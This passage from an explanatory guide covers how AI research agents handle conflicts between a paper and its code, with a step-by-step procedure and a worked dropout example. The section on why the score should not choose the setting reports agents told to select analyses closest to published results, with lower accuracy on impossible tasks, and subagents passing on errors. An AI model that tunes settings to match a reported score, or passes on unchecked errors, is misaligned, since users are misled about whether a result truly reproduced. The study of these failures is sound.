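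The rule fails when the text omits a detail or is wrong. One economics paper reported an F-statistic, a number that summarises the strength of a statistical relationship, without naming the version. In the experiment by Kohler and colleagues, two agents worked from that same description. One used a software package's default, and its table got a D. The other reconstructed the version that the paper's code computes and got a B. Printed results can also be wrong. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a published table that gives one estimate two stars for statistical significance, although its z-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the table's own legend. Every reproduction differed from the paper on that cell, including runs that matched it everywhere else.

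Code has to specify details that a paper can leave out, such as which F-statistic to compute, so an agent that follows the code has less to guess. The published numbers also came from some program, which is why Kohler and colleagues ended up treating code as the authority on what the original authors did. But the released program may not be the one that produced the numbers, and an agent that copies it also copies its bugs.

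A third position is to run both versions and see which one gives the reported number. That number may be the only public trace of the program the authors ran, so it is worth using. The test works well if the two versions give clearly different results and nothing else differs between the agent's program and the authors'. But a match can still mislead. The old forecasting scores came from the loader that dropped test windows, so matching them would have favoured the faulty loader. In the STAI-X audit by Dong and colleagues, the table still reproduced even though the code that generated its data used a different threshold from the paper's, so an agent that stopped at the match would have missed the conflict.

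The last position is to ask the authors. They can settle questions of fact that rerunning the code can't. The teams that responded at STAI-X had a publication at stake, though. If the paper is older, its authors may have changed jobs or lost the files, and they may misremember what they did.

A request for a training log may be more likely to succeed than a request for more code. Hicsonmez and colleagues, who want authors to submit logs with their papers, note that logging is already common and that logs seldom raise privacy, licensing or security problems. A log that recorded the learning rate could settle the conflict in Keegan and Ruthotto's paper within minutes, though it would not rule out other faults, such as leaked test data.

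Users seldom know what the authors ran, but they can say what they want the result for, and the choice between the paper and the code usually depends on that.

### The choice depends on the task

An agent may be trying to test a paper's claim, reproduce the number it reports, or build the best system it can. The PPO and forecasting loader cases show how much these tasks differ.

| Task | PPO | Forecasting loader |
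|---|---|---|
| Test the stated claim | Compare PPO's objective with TRPO's, using the same extra steps in both programs | Score every test window |
| Recover the reported number | Run the commit behind the number, extra steps included | Drop the last batch, at the original batch size |
| Build the best system | Keep the steps that help and consider dropping value clipping | Choose settings on validation data, then score every test window |

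To test a claim, the agent should follow the paper and correct only evident misprints. ReproBridge's rule suits this task. Testing a claim about *why* a method works also requires a comparison in which everything else is equal, so the PPO test in the table gives both programs the extra steps.

To reproduce a reported number, the agent should follow the best evidence of what the authors ran. That is often the released code, but it may be an older commit, a saved configuration or an author's reply. If the evidence points to a bug, the agent should reproduce the bug and report it. A successful reproduction explains where the number came from but doesn't show that it is a good measure of the method.

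When the aim is to build the best system, the paper's setting and the code's setting are two candidates with no special authority, and the agent can try others. It should compare the candidates on validation data kept separate from the test set, then score the best one on the test set once.

This could let the agent avoid any rule. If the paper's setting scores badly, the agent could decide that its task had always been to recover the reported number. To prevent this, it should record its task before any scored run.

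Some projects combine tasks. An agent that proposes a new method is building a system, but it also needs a baseline, which should be the version other researchers mean when they use the baseline's name. If a paper and its code define two plausible baselines, the agent should run both when it can, because reporting only the weaker one would exaggerate the new method's advantage.

### A procedure

These steps apply to each conflict that could affect a result.

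1. *Fix the purpose before seeing results.* Write down which task this is and which source takes precedence. Also decide how many runs to do and with which random seeds. *ReproBridge* required the people who produced its reference scores to settle unspecified seeds and repetitions before looking at any score. The published number can stay visible, as it did for them, provided that it doesn't influence these choices.

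2. *Locate both statements.* Extract the paper's requirement before reading the code that implements it, as ReproBridge's agents did in their separate search for contradictions. An agent that reads the code first may interpret a vague sentence to fit. Baumgärtner and Gurevych recorded what the paper describes, what the code implements and how they differ, along with quotations from the paper and the names of the relevant files. Check too that the program actually reaches the line in question, because a setting in one file may override it.

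3. *Classify the conflict.* Decide whether it is a difference, a code omission or a paper omission. Like *Dude*, the agent should count a partial match as a conflict. Partial matches are easy to wave through. They include code that does what the paper describes only under some condition, or for only some of the data. Rule out plain misunderstandings at this point, especially over units. When Kohler and colleagues looked informally at large deviations in their reproductions, most came from scaling, such as dollars in a paper and cents in its data.

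4. *Check configurations, commit history and reported issues.* Find out which value the launch scripts pass to the program, whether the value changed after the experiments, and whether an older commit matches the paper better. Then read the repository's issues. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 reproducibility problems that people had reported on 1,149 machine-learning papers, selected from a pool of 12,686. A small set of heavily used repositories accounts for many of the reports, so an empty issue page is weak evidence that the code is sound.

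5. *Run both versions if affordable.* Give each the same number of runs and change nothing else. With several conflicts, start from one complete version and switch one setting at a time. Three conflicts then need four versions instead of eight, and ten need 11 instead of 1,024. This shortcut can miss settings that matter only in combination, as some of PPO's steps may. If training is too expensive, try a small test of the disputed function, such as feeding the loss two answers of different lengths.

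6. *Choose by the rule from the first step.* If the new evidence shows that the rule was a mistake, change it openly and report the results under both rules.

7. *Flag the choice.* Put the flag next to the result, with both locations, the setting used and the reason. If the agent didn't measure the effect, it should say so instead of guessing that the effect is small.

8. *Carry the flag into every derived result.* A later average, chart, baseline or summary that uses the number needs the same flag or a link to it. Before releasing a paper of its own, the agent should also compare that paper with its own code. *ScientistOne* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which a language model reads the method section and the code side by side and judges whether the description is faithful.

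The last step is the easiest to skip, because by then the agent is usually working on something else. Storing the flag as a field in the results file is safer than writing it as a sentence in a report, since a summary can drop the sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* found that several subagents passed on mistakes from their input, and that these mistakes reached the final report. A flag would have given the next agent a reason to check, though it would not have corrected the mistakes.

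Without such a trail, one result can also be mistaken for two. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) uses the term "replication laundering" for a claim that one AI system generates, another cites as prior evidence, and a later text presents as confirmed. Suppose an agent reports 80% accuracy after silently choosing the code's setting, and a second agent copies the figure into a table of baselines. A third agent finds 80% in both the report and the table and counts two sources. If the table had included the identifier of the original run, the third agent could have seen that both figures came from the same measurement.

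Flags also make later corrections possible. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a scientific record that lists a claim's publication separately from its current standing and links corrections to later work that depends on the claim. If derived results are flagged, someone who learns which setting the authors used can search for the results that need changing.

### When to stop and ask

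ReproBridge's guides list about 26 ambiguities per paper. A user who received 26 questions about every paper would soon stop reading them, so an agent should settle most conflicts by its rule, flag them and continue.

The agent should stop and ask the user if the purpose is unclear and the two settings lead to different conclusions. It should also ask before committing to anything expensive or irreversible, such as a month of training with a disputed loss function. It should stop if it would have to invent something essential, such as missing data. Asking the authors makes sense when only they can know the answer and the answer would change what the agent reports.

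A user should be able to answer the agent's question without opening the code. For example, the agent could write, "The paper describes 100 rounds of training, but the code runs 300. Do you want to test the paper's claim or match its published score? Running both would take 400 rounds." The agent can meanwhile do any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Consulting more language models is a poor substitute for asking the authors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that shared so many errors that it was equivalent to about two independent votes. Specialised auditors also make mistakes. Shen and colleagues report that ReAgent's overall verdict on agent-written repositories was correct in 70.83% of cases, twice Codex's rate. A panel's agreement or an auditor's verdict can help an agent decide what to check next, but neither can show which setting the authors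 used.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a paper describes an image classifier trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, so each training step switches off a random tenth of the network's units. The paper reports 79.8% accuracy, but the released code uses a rate of 0.3. An agent has to test the paper's claim, so it decides in advance to follow the paper and to train five times at each rate.

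At the paper's rate, the five runs average 80.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. ReproBridge's formula gives a margin of about 1.5 points, so a new run should usually fall between 78.5 and 81.5. The published 79.8 is well inside that range. If the agent had trained only at this rate, it would have reported a match and might have concluded that the authors used 0.1. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the results at the other rate.

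Suppose first that the code's rate gives an average score of 77.0, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its interval is then 75.5 to 78.5, which excludes 79.8. Under the t-distribution used in the formula, a score of 79.8 is about 140 times as likely at the paper's rate as at the code's. This is strong evidence that the program that produced the published number was closer to the paper's version than to the released code. The authors may have changed the default after the experiments.

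The match isn't proof, because the authors may have run a third program. They could have trained at 0.3 and then combined several models, a step missing from both the paper and the code, and that step might have added 2.8 points to produce exactly 79.8. ReproBridge notes more generally in its appendix that two different procedures can have the same expected score. An agent that finds logs or gets a reply from the authors should give that evidence more weight than the match.

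If the code's rate instead gave an average of 79.6, with an interval from 78.1 to 81.1, the published score would be compatible with both rates. The published score would also be exactly 0.2 from each average, so it would give no reason to prefer either rate.

More runs would hardly help. They would measure the two averages more precisely, but the published score would still be a single observation with a spread of about half a point. Even if the paper had reported 80.1, that score would be only about 1.6 times as likely at the paper's dropout rate as at the code's. The agent should report that the published score can't be used to identify which rate produced it. It can add that the choice seems to make little difference to accuracy here, though dropout might matter more on another dataset.

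In both versions of the example, the agent uses 0.1 for its main result because it chose that rate before it had any scores. The runs at 0.3 affect only what it can say about the released code and about how much the conflict matters.

### Why the score should not choose the setting

An agent could instead try every combination of disputed settings and keep the one that comes closest to 79.8. Suppose there are three conflicts with two options each, giving eight combinations, and that every combination averages 79.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single run has about a 9% chance of landing within 0.2 of the published score. If the agent runs all eight once and keeps the closest, it has about a 54% chance of finding such a match. Its report would then look like a successful reproduction, although none of the eight combinations averages the published score.

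If the agent picks a setting because it matches the published score, it can't then use the match as a test of that score. When the task is to recover the score, the agent can search for settings that match it, but it has to report how many combinations it tried and present the best match as a guess about what the authors ran. It can test the guess on another result from the paper that it didn't use in the search.

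Picking the highest score causes a similar problem when the agent is building a system. If two settings are equally good and each is run once on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the higher score will exceed their true mean by about 0.28 points on average. The agent should therefore use validation data to choose between settings.

Instructions can push agents towards this kind of search. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to explore defensible alternative analyses and select the results closest to the paper's. Among agents that had the paper, Codex's accuracy on the benchmark's ten impossible tasks was 90% without this instruction and 60% with it. Claude Code's was 63.3% without it and 70% with it, so for Claude the harm seems to come from having the paper, not from the instruction. Codex's accuracy over all tasks rose from 65.4% to 74.1% with the instruction, mainly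 because it gave up less often, so the overall score alone would make the instruction look like an improvement.

In one ReproBridge experiment on statistical sampling, a single simulation got stuck and left three measurements undefined. Opus 5 declined to redraw only that simulation, because that would have meant selecting a repetition by its outcome. The three measurements stayed undefined, but a reader can trust that Opus 5 didn't select the other results this way.

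### A model report

For the first version of the worked example, in which the code's rate gives 77.0, the flag could read as follows. The file name and commit are invented too.

> The paper's training appendix gives a dropout rate of 0.1, but `train.py` at commit 4e1c7a2 uses 0.3. This result uses 0.1 because the task was to test the paper's claim, and the choice was made before any scored runs. Over five runs at each rate, accuracy was 80.0 (SD 0.5) at 0.1 and 77.0 (SD 0.5) at 0.3. The published accuracy of 79.8 fits 0.1 much better, but the authors have not confirmed which rate they used. The discrepancy affects the accuracy reported here and anything calculated from it. This note should stay with the number.
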